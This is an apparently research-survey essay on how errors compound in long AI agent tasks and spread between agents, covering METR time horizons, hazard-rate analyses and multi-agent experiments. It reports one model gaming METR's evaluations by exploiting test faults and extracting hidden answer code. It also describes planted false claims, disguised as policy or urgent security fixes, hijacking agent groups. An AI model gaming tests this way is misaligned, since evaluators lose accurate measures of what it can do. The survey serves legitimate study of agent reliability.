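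*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) describes a small test in which a Llama 3 model was given the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". In one attempt, the model said this wasn't true and named Facebook instead. In others, it carried on with the error. The test shows that recovery is possible, but one planted mistake about a famous person can't show how often models recover, and a model may find its own subtle mistakes much harder to notice. Sawtell-Rickson also points out that LeCun's alternative, a world model, would make errors that accumulate as it predicts further ahead, so it needs a solution to the same problem.

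Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes replacing the formula with a model that has two states, on the right track and off it. Suppose an agent on track has a 1% chance per step of leaving, and an agent off track has a 20% chance per step of returning. Let s be the long-run share of time on track. Departures and returns must balance, so

0.01 × s = 0.20 × (1 − s)

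which gives s = 0.20/0.21, or about 95%. The agent makes as many mistakes as in the original example, but each one lasts five steps on average. However long it runs, the chance of finding it on track stays at about 95%. If the chance of returning were only 1% per step, the share would be 50%, so an agent's ability to repair mistakes can matter as much as how rarely it makes them.

Some errors cannot be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If one error in twenty is fatal in this sense, the chance of a fatal error is about 0.05% per step, and the half-life rises from 70 steps to about 1,400 (ln 2 / 0.0005). The share of runs without a fatal error still declines exponentially, to less than one in a hundred after 10,000 steps.

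LeCun's own definition fits this version well. If leaving the tree of correct answers means that no continuation can make the answer correct, then e includes only fatal errors, not mistakes that the model later repairs. His formula is then right by construction, but nobody can estimate e by counting visible mistakes. In the example, that count would overstate e twentyfold.

A 20% chance of returning is only an illustration, and the chance may vary. A mistake may take one step to undo if the agent notices it at once, but may be nearly permanent once the agent has built on it for an hour. Recovery is easier with a verifier, which is a check outside the agent's own judgment, such as a test suite or a program that checks mathematical proofs. A verifier can reject a bad step before anything depends on it.

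### Every step right, or a usable result

A run can contain errors and still produce something useful. With a 1% error rate per step, a run of 100 steps has a 37% chance of containing no errors, but a 98% chance of containing three or fewer. If a useful result allowed at most three errors regardless of length, a run of 1,000 steps would have only about a 1% chance of staying within that limit. If the limit grew in proportion to length, to 30 errors in 1,000 steps, the run would almost certainly stay within it. Longer runs are therefore less likely to succeed when the task tolerates a fixed number of errors, but may be more likely to succeed when it tolerates a fixed share.

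*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a formal version of the pessimistic case in which an output is acceptable if it is close enough to a reference answer, so a paraphrase need not count as an error. If each step has at least a probability ε of producing a token that is too far off by itself, the chance of an acceptable output of length L is at most γe^(−εL), where the factor γ shrinks as earlier errors cause further ones. The proof assumes that later tokens never undo an error. Tolerating small deviations therefore does not by itself defeat LeCun's argument, as long as serious errors remain possible at every step and none can be repaired.

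Majumdar expects the damage to vary by task. In code, most errors affect only nearby lines, and a program can check those lines before the rest is written. In a poem, one wrong word may spoil a rhyme or the tone of the whole poem, and no checker can fully judge an unfinished poem. The contrast is plausible, but the mathematics supports it only weakly, because the guarantee for code also allows an exponential decline. Majumdar does prove that a perfect verifier never makes γ smaller, since correcting an error stops it from causing others.

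The difference between faultless and usable work matters even more for a population than for a single agent. If 100 agents each take 70 steps at a 1% error rate, the chance that all 7,000 steps are right is practically zero, yet on average about half the agents make no mistakes. Adding agents adds steps, as in the argument from disorder, but the formula predicts that the whole population will fail only if every step by every agent has to be right. Agents that depend on one another's work come closer to that condition than agents on separate tasks.

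### What would settle the dispute

Miranda accepts the formula's algebra and rightly places the disagreement in the error model. Independent, permanent errors at a constant rate do produce an exponential decline, but people disagree about whether real systems make errors of that kind. To test this, Miranda proposes measuring the success rates of systems with a verifier on outputs of different lengths and comparing how well the original formula and the two-state model fit them, but gives no results.

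Under the original formula, success plotted on a logarithmic scale falls in a straight line as task length increases. A declining hazard rate gradually flattens the line, and a rising one steepens it. If agents can recover from errors and no errors are fatal, the line soon becomes level. We can distinguish these shapes using measured failure rates on long tasks, but we can't use those rates to distinguish an agent that seldom errs and never recovers from one that errs often and repairs nearly everything, because both produce a straight line with a gentle slope. Telling them apart requires examining the runs and counting the repairs.

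## How errors build up in one agent's long task

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has published the best-known measurements of how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. They show that the length of task at which an agent fails half the time has grown from minutes to at least 16 hours since 2023. It is less clear how an agent's chance of failure changes during a task. One analysis of METR's data concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it goes on, but a later one argued that the data cannot show this.

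### How METR measures time horizons

METR gives people and agents the same tasks and compares the agents' success with the time people need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 170 tasks, mostly in software, which take people between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for the computer). One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts to measure how long the tasks take, and researchers estimated the times for another 21 tasks.

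Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and software scores every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself spends on them.

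In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours". A correction in March lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%. In the original analysis, horizons doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's revised set of tasks, estimates that horizons for recent models double about every 3.5 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year.

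According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Cheating also makes horizons hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test, and its measured horizon was much longer if evaluators counted those attempts as successes rather than failures. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

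Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. By then, METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities still improved exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

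### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for METR's original results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning it is equally likely to fail in each minute of work the task would take a human. This is the constant-error formula with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

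The proposal can be tested against METR's data. If the hazard rate is constant, the horizon at 80% success should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the horizon at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR's horizons were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given how noisy the data were.

Later figures fit a constant hazard rate less well. METR published horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. A constant hazard rate would put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes. One pair of values can't refute the proposal, because METR reads both off a fitted curve with wide margins of error. But other models deviate in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard rate would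 make them about three times shorter. Agents therefore fail more often on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon than a constant hazard rate predicts.

Ord also noticed that people's results did not fit a constant hazard rate. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have completed only about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. (Ord's paper prints 6% instead of 0.4%, but 6% is the figure for six hours.) This might mean that people are better than agents at repairing earlier mistakes. Or it might only mean that the sample mixed more and less able people, since the less able would fail early and the more able would go on to complete the longest tasks. Ord noted in a footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on an agent's results.

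### Whether failure becomes less likely as a task goes on

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton tried a curve that allows the hazard rate to change. It can be written in terms of the 50% horizon h as

p = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it becomes more likely to fail. Statisticians call this the Weibull model.

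Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, and Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard rate was therefore not constant. Most of the estimates were around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people, and they had changed little over the years. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard rates were lower throughout a task.

A lower k with the same 50% horizon makes very long tasks easier and short tasks less reliable. For a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the two curves give these lengths:

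| Required chance of success | Constant hazard rate (k = 1) | Declining hazard rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 15 seconds |

On a task that takes a person 24 hours, the agent has about a 3% chance of success under the constant rate and about a 16% chance under the declining rate. The declining rate makes the agent more likely to finish very long tasks but less reliable on short ones.

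Opus 4.5's two published horizons fit the Weibull curve if k is about 0.48, so Ord expected Hamilton's estimate of k to be closer to the human value. Instead, it was similar to the estimates for other agents. Ord suspected that the mismatch was noise, since there are few data for any single model. The choice of curve is also uncertain. METR's fits slightly better than Hamilton's, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. Ord concluded that nobody knows the 99% horizons with any confidence.

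The forum post *on economics of a s i agents* uses the declining hazard rate to argue that dividing a long plan among several agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry it, because each new agent starts again at the high initial rate. This argument holds only if the hazard rate declines within each task, not just on average over many tasks.

Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy and half are hard. An agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour's worth of an easy task and a 30% chance of getting through each hour's worth of a hard one. These chances stay the same throughout each task.

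| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 3% | 38% | 16% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 1% | 33% | 12% |

The agent's hazard rate is constant in every task, but the average alone makes it appear to fall from 40% to 12% an hour. This happens because the agent has nearly always failed on hard tasks by the third hour, so almost all the remaining successes are on easy ones.

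Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem affects any curve of the kind METR and Hamilton fitted. Even a perfectly measured curve can't rule out a hazard rate that rises within each task, because a suitable mixture of easier and harder tasks would produce the same curve. Hamilton's values below 1 are therefore compatible with a declining, constant or rising rate within each task.

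Running the same task twice can distinguish these possibilities. In the example, the agent succeeds on both runs of a one-hour task 81% of the time if the task is easy and 9% if it is hard, or 45% on average. This matches its success rate on two-hour tasks because, at a constant hazard rate, two separate hours are as risky as two consecutive ones. If instead all tasks are equally hard and the hazard rate declines within each task, the agent still completes 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks, but it completes both runs of a one-hour task only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Two short runs are then riskier than one long run because the agent goes through the dangerous first hour twice. If the hazard rate rose within tasks, two short runs would be safer than one long run, and the agent would complete both short runs more than 45% of the time.

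Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data, one with 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs and the other with 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. For each model, Zhao compared how often both runs in a pair succeeded with how often single runs succeeded on longer tasks. If the hazard rate is constant, both runs in a pair succeed as often as a single run does on tasks twice as long. If the rate declines, the matching tasks are more than twice as long, and if it rises, they are less than twice as long.

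Runs that start together can fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a fault in shared computers. This would make pairs agree more often and could look like a rising hazard rate. Zhao therefore repeated the test using only pairs from different batches, which METR had started at least an hour apart.

None of the analyses that Zhao treats as formal evidence showed a declining hazard rate. In the older release, results for all five of the strongest models were inconsistent with both a declining and a constant rate. GPT-5 succeeded in both of two runs about as often as it succeeded in a single run on tasks 1.2 times as long, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 1.5. A separate analysis that Zhao cites similarly found that the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for a single run, whereas constant hazard rates would make it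 four times shorter.

The newer release gives weaker evidence. Only five of its ten strongest models had enough runs in different batches, and the results for three of those contradicted a constant or declining rate. When Zhao used only tasks whose lengths came from timed human attempts rather than estimates, none of the ten models' results contradicted it, even with pairs from the same batch. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which can't be confirmed from the data. Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, and that Zhao checked the proofs and results. Independent checks of the positive finding would be useful, but the negative finding, that a single curve can't show a declining hazard rate, follows from standard results in statistics.

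Even a clear result would not prove that errors build up within a task, because METR's data never include the same task at two lengths. Four-hour tasks may be more than twice as hard for an agent from the start, and comparing them with two-hour tasks would then give the same result as if the agent's mistakes had accumulated. Zhao suggests testing for this by cutting the same task off at several points, running each version repeatedly and planting errors in some of the runs.

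### How an agent's own errors affect its later steps

Some experiments already plant errors, although in much simpler tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests how long a model can carry out a plan it is given. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The words were the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to execute the steps.

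All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. One early mistake could not account for this fall, because a turn counted as accurate if the model made the right change to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

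To find out why accuracy declined, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. They made it fully correct in some runs and inserted a chosen share of wrong answers in others, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, so length alone did not explain the decline. Length affected larger models less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct. Their accuracy still fell when the record was full of mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a series of errors with more errors.

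Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Qwen3 models trained to do this kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewards success at the task more than plausible continuation. Another is that they worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier record helped models that don't reason first, but asking them to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem.

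Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not process more than six words in a turn with 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words with reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

A model that resists self-conditioning may still fail to repair a mistake it has already made. If its running total is wrong by seven, it can add every later number correctly and still finish wrong by seven. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested this kind of error with Qwen3-8B, a small model that was not reasoning before its answers. The model numbered the records in a ledger one at a time. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of its earlier answers so that the number was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued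 counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the correct number came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

The same experiment shows that one run can have several hazard rates. The model was also supposed to flag records it had seen before, and its chance of a first mistake at this rose from about 0.2% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% after that. Part of the increase came from wrongly flagging new records as repeats, which it did once before step 200 and 39 times after. Its arithmetic stayed roughly as accurate, so a single failure rate for the whole task would hide these differences.

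Nobody appears to have published a test of self-conditioning on the strongest models of 2026. Serval used an older, small model, so its result does not show how those models behave. If they resemble the reasoning versions of Qwen3, they should be much less prone to copying their own mistakes, but those mistakes may still affect later steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that invalid actions are the most common mistakes in long tasks and that most of them result from an earlier error.

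Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on the feedback it gets. The same study found that agents writing software often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered because the programs they ran exposed the problem. Agents operating ordinary computer applications noticed their mistakes but, without such feedback, stayed stuck. This fits an earlier improvement observed by Kwa and colleagues, who found that 12 of 31 sampled GPT-4 failures happened because the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. This was true of only 2 of 32 failures by OpenAI's later o1 model, although o1's failures were on harder tasks.

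As models get better at other things, their ability to find their own mistakes without feedback may not improve as much. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it on their own and can make it worse. It also discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but ones that lie deeper in the reasoning, where their own review is least likely to find them. If so, a stronger agent could run for much longer before its first serious mistake but be less able to recover from it.

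### Whether long runs must fail

The fitted curves all fall towards zero as tasks get longer, which supports the claim that agents fail on sufficiently long tasks, but not the claim that the limit on length is fixed. If the hazard rate is constant, GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes means an 18% chance of failing in each minute of human work, while a horizon of 16 hours means a chance of about 0.07%. The horizon grew more than 270-fold in about three years. It has become harder to measure, but that doesn't suggest it has stopped growing.

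Agents are highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. Even with a constant hazard rate, an agent that completes 16-hour tasks 50% of the time would reach 99% only on tasks of 14 minutes or less. If the hazard rate declines over the task, with k at 0.6, that limit falls to less than a minute. If horizons double every four months and the curves keep their shape, agents would need about two more years to complete 16-hour tasks 99% of the time under the constant rate, and more than three under the declining rate. Nobody can check these figures directly yet, because METR's original data were too limited to measure horizons confidently even at 95%.

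Horizons may also be shorter in ordinary work. METR scored all its original tasks automatically and included none in which agents interacted with one another. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, such as those with a changing environment. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart had predicted. This evidence concerns messy research work and doesn't contradict METR's results on well-defined tasks, but it gives reason not to assume that an agent with a 16-hour horizon can replace two days of human work.

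How much reliability an agent needs depends on the task. An agent that runs a payroll must succeed nearly every time, but one that looks for a way into a computer network may need only one success, and its user can restart it whenever it fails. Retrying helps less than the average success rate suggests, however, because runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. In the example with easy and hard tasks, an agent that completes 60% of one-hour tasks on the first attempt completes 75% within two attempts, compared with 84% if the outcomes were independent. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, all of a model's runs on a task in METR's data had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected under independence.

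## How errors spread between agents

A mistake by an agent working alone usually spoils only that agent's task. In a group, other agents may read the mistake, build on it and pass it on. How far it spreads depends on which agents read one another's messages, how readily they accept what they read, and how soon the mistake is corrected.

### How one agent's mistake becomes another's input

Agents receive one another's work as text, and a false claim in that text looks much like a true one. Suppose a research agent reports that a company's revenue was $40 million when it was $4 million. A second agent, asked to value the company, might repeat the figure, or it might produce a valuation that depends on the figure without mentioning it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts both as adopting the error, but not a case where the agent mentions the figure only to reject it.

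The way agents are connected determines where an error can spread. In a chain, each agent reads only what earlier agents produced, so an error can only move forward. In a star, a coordinator exchanges messages with every worker, but the workers don't read one another's messages. A worker's error reaches the other workers only if the coordinator accepts it, while the coordinator's errors can reach every worker directly. In a mesh, every agent reads every message, so an error can reach the whole group in one round, and an agent may then receive it from several others.

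Xie and colleagues use a simple rule for an agent that hears the same error from several neighbours. If neighbour j would cause the agent to adopt the error with probability pⱼ, independently of the other neighbours, the chance that the agent adopts it is

1 − ∏(1 − pⱼ)

The symbol ∏ means the terms are multiplied together. Each term is the chance that one neighbour has no effect, so their product is the chance that none of them does. If each of three neighbours has a 0.3 chance of passing on the error, the product is 0.7³, or 0.343. The agent adopts the error about 66% of the time, compared with 30% if only one neighbour had shared it.

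The assumption of independence may be wrong, and the true chance could be lower or higher than 66%. If an agent's belief depends only on the claim and not on who passes it on, three neighbours have no more effect than one, and the chance stays at 30%. If the agent treats agreement as confirmation, the chance could be higher than 66%, even when all three neighbours copied the claim from the same source.

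### Where a planted error goes

Xie and colleagues studied how an error spreads through a group by planting one in the instructions of the agent that started the work. The error was a plausible but outdated notice about a data source's move. They tested six software frameworks for building groups of agents, with three or four agents in each group. Every agent eventually adopted the error in five of the frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth, a chain built with LangChain.

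The layout affected how fast the error spread more than how far. In the chains, the error passed from one agent to the next. In a star built with LangGraph, it reached most of the group by the second step, and in the meshes it reached everyone within about three steps. Some groups included a reviewer, which did not reliably stop the error.

In a star, the spread also depended heavily on where the error began. When Xie and colleagues planted the error in the coordinator, it infected 100% of the group in both star frameworks. When they planted it in a worker, the infection rate was 10% in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. A coordinator can therefore limit the spread of its workers' errors, but the layout has no similar check on errors that start in the coordinator.

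These experiments are close to a worst case, because the error was part of the agents' instructions, which developers train agents to follow. Xie and colleagues also inserted a false claim as an ordinary message. The claim then reached the final result in at most 12% of runs for nearly every combination of framework and task. The exception was MetaGPT, a chain framework, where the claim reached the final result in 47% of runs on multi-step logic and calculation problems.

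False claims spread much further when the message presented them as company policy or an urgent security fix, reaching the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI. An agent's honest mistake is neither an instruction nor a disguised attack, so its chance of spreading probably lies between these extremes.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how much planted errors reduce the accuracy of a group's final answers. Groups of agents answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the input that the agents shared, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The effect of a shared error also depended on how the agents were connected. With the same model, accuracy fell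 from 38% to 8% in a mesh and from 34% to 28% in a group with a feedback loop.

Most errors that reached only one agent did little damage, at least when the other agents had good evidence on the question. An error in a source that all the agents read, such as a shared memory, is more dangerous.

Late correction also leaves more work to repair. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step of a MetaGPT run, one round of work already contained the error, compared with about four rounds when they intervened at the sixth step. These counts measure only how much faulty work had accumulated, so they do not show that a late correction would fail.

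### Whether groups make more errors than single agents

A group of agents may spread an error and still fail less often than a single agent would, if its members catch enough other mistakes. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* on six kinds of task: web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, fixing software, and using a command line. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 260 combinations of model, task and agent layout.

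The study compared a single agent with four kinds of group: a star, a mesh whose members debated, a hybrid star whose workers could also message one another, and a set of independent agents that did not communicate. The system joined the independent agents' answers together without comparing them. Each group had the same total budget as the single agent, an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt.

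Error amplification is the group's error rate divided by the single agent's. A value of 1.2 means the group fails 20% more often, and a value below 1 means it fails less often. Kim and colleagues call this the task-level factor. They also estimate a trace-level factor from the agents' logs, which is meant to capture the extra work that coordination failures cause. The task-level values below are calculated from the success rates they report.

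| Layout | Task-level, average | Task-level, financial analysis | Task-level, Minecraft planning | Trace-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.18 | 0.69 | 1.92 | 17.2 |
| Mesh | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 1.03 | 0.61 | 1.51 | 5.1 |
| Star | 1.01 | 0.57 | 1.66 | 4.4 |

(The paper gives a task-level range of about 1.1 to 1.3, but among these averages only the one for independent agents falls within it.)

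On average, agents that communicated failed about as often as a single agent. The type of task mattered much more. Financial analysis divides naturally, so one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three moves: look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft. A group assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Their messages used up tokens that the group needed for the task.

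Kim and colleagues attribute the trace-level figure of 17.2 to the lack of any check before the answers are combined. The figure does not measure the rate at which errors spread from agent to agent, because independent agents exchange no messages. Kim and colleagues also found that the trace-level factor had no statistically significant effect on success once they accounted for other measures, such as efficiency.

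Communication between agents reduced some errors and introduced others. Single agents failed to use information they already had at a rate of 16% to 25%, compared with 8% for the star. But communication also made coordination failures possible, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, which a single agent cannot make. These made up 12% of the hybrid's errors, compared with about 2% for the star and 3% for the mesh.

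The fixed token budget and the small groups, which never had more than nine agents, limit how far these results apply to large populations. Each extra agent left fewer tokens for the others, but a company that buys more computing power as it adds agents would avoid part of this problem. The best-supported finding was that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks, because there was less room to improve and coordination still used tokens.

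### Why extra reviewers may not help

Adding agents to check the work does not necessarily make a group's results more consistent. Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, gave 89 command-line tasks to a single agent and to chains of three, five and seven agents. The chains included testers, and the longer ones also had an approver that could send work back. The researchers ran each arrangement three to five times and, among the tasks it solved at least once, counted those it solved every time.

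| Agents (GPT-5-mini) | Tasks solved per run | Solved tasks that were solved in every run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 42% |
| 3 | 34% | 46% |
| 5 | 35% | 36% |
| 7 | 32% | 46% |

The dip at five agents may be partly an artefact, because Sander and colleagues ran that group five times, and solving a task every time is harder over more runs. The seven-agent group also ran out of time far more often than the others. Even so, none of the groups was much more consistent than a single agent. With the weaker GPT-5-nano, of the tasks an arrangement solved at least once, it solved no more than 11% in every run. A group that succeeds at a task once may therefore fail at it the next time.

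Sander and colleagues suggest that later agents accept the way earlier ones framed the problem, so a tester checks whether the work fits that framing without asking whether the framing is right. They did not test this explanation, but it fits one of their observations. In 72% of the three-agent group's attempts with GPT-5-mini, the tester never sent work back, although the group solved only about a third of the tasks.

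*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 study by Mert Cemri and others, covers a broader range of causes. According to Xie and colleagues, it sorts the failures in more than 1,600 records of agents working in groups into 14 types under three headings: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and failure to verify the work. Misalignment here means that agents work at cross purposes, not that their goals differ from people's. Weak delegation and ambiguous instructions are recurring root causes. The vague instruction that led Anthropic's research agents to study different semiconductor shortages is an example of poor design.

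A group can also fail when no agent states anything false. Xie and colleagues describe a travel system whose agents made conflicting bookings after an airline cancelled a flight. Each booking could have been sensible on its own, but nothing checked whether they were compatible. Checking the agents' claims against the facts would not detect this kind of failure.

### Finding the agent that amplifies an error

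To repair a group of agents, people need to know which ones make errors worse. Yu and colleagues developed a method called REPA to estimate this. They run the group on the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed between the two runs.

REPA uses these scores to estimate separately how errors from outside or from other agents change an agent's input, and how a change in its input alters its output. In a simplified version, each agent multiplies the error by a single number. The error shrinks if the number is below 1, stays the same if it is 1, and grows if it is above 1. In a chain of three agents with values of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the final output changes by 0.6 times the original error. If the error can take several paths to the final output, REPA adds their contributions.

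The full method replaces each number with a table because one kind of error can cause another. For example, a factual error may lead the next agent to make up a supporting detail. REPA tracks four kinds of error: factual errors, made-up content, departures from the source and irrelevance to the task.

Yu and colleagues tested whether these estimates could predict the effect of planted errors on new questions. REPA ranked the test conditions by the error's predicted effect on the output, and this ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 would be perfect. A method that ignored the steps between the planted error and the output reached 0.47. REPA was only slightly better than that method at predicting the size of the effect, so it is more useful for comparing layouts than for predicting how much damage an error will do.

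REPA also helped to locate faults. When the researchers disabled one agent's function, REPA identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose work had changed most. In a separate repair test, disabling agents' functions reduced accuracy from 32% to about 17%. Restoring the instructions of the one agent REPA selected raised it to about 31%.

Fixing one agent can therefore sometimes correct a whole group. But REPA needs a record of what each agent read and wrote, which people may not have if the agents run on someone else's computers. Yu and colleagues also tested it only on open Qwen models, using planted errors. REPA does not predict when agents will make new mistakes of their own.

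### When an error dies out and when it spreads

In a large population, the fate of an error depends on how many other agents each erring agent passes it to, on average, before something corrects it. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infectious diseases and call it R. One erring agent passes the error to R others on average, they pass it to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, these numbers shrink, and the average total is

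1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

If R is 0.8, an error reaches five agents on average, including the first, and then dies out. If R is 1.5, the tenth generation alone contains about 58 agents, and the error keeps spreading until few agents are left to adopt it.

Even when R is above 1, an error may die out by chance before it spreads far. Suppose each agent passes an error to 1.5 others on average (R = 1.5), with the number varying randomly according to a Poisson distribution. A single error then has about a 42% chance of dying out, but the chance that five separate errors all die out is only about 1%. A larger population makes more errors, so it is more likely to produce one that spreads. This supports the argument from disorder, but only if R is above 1.

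R can be broken down into quantities that people can influence. Suppose k other agents read an erring agent's messages in each round, each reader adopts the error with probability p, and the erring agent has a chance δ of being corrected in each round. It then keeps the error for 1/δ rounds on average, so as long as few readers have already adopted it,

R = kp/δ

With five readers per message, a 4% chance of adoption and a 25% chance of correction, R is 0.8. With ten readers, R rises to 1.6 and the error can spread, even though no agent has become less reliable.

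Xie and colleagues derive the same condition for networks in which some agents have more readers than others. They replace k with the spectral radius, a property of the whole network. When they planted a meaningless codeword in a mesh of five agents, the best-fitting values were 0.37 for p and 0.025 for δ. With four readers per agent, R would be about 59, far above the threshold. A false claim might spread less easily than the codeword, which agents had little reason to reject or correct.

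The threshold is a poor guide to how far errors spread in short chains. If each agent passes its work to only one successor, an error cannot multiply, so R is at most 1. Planted errors still reached nearly every agent in the chains Xie and colleagues tested, because those chains had only four agents.

People can lower R by limiting who reads each message, making agents less likely to accept claims, or correcting errors sooner. Xie and colleagues built a filter that mainly does the last two. It intercepts each message, splits it into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If it finds a contradiction, it blocks the message and sends it back for revision. Depending on its settings, it can also check uncertain claims against outside evidence.

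In a star network built with LangGraph, the fastest version of the filter reduced the estimated p from 0.42 to 0.07 and the share of agents with the error at the end from 80% to 18%. A stricter version reduced that share to 4%. Across three frameworks, the filter kept the error out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs, compared with 32% when agents were asked to review their own work. The strictest version used about 58,000 tokens per usable result, compared with 13,000 for self-review.

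When Xie and colleagues let the filter detect false claims but not block them, the filter barely helped. Only 3% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2% without any defence.

The same formula applies to anything agents can copy, including useful discoveries and unwanted behaviour, such as a way to cheat on a test. All of these can spread if agents readily adopt what others write. A population whose agents rarely do so is less likely to be ruined by an error, but also less likely to benefit from a discovery. The argument from disorder therefore needs a reason why errors would spread while useful knowledge stays where it began.

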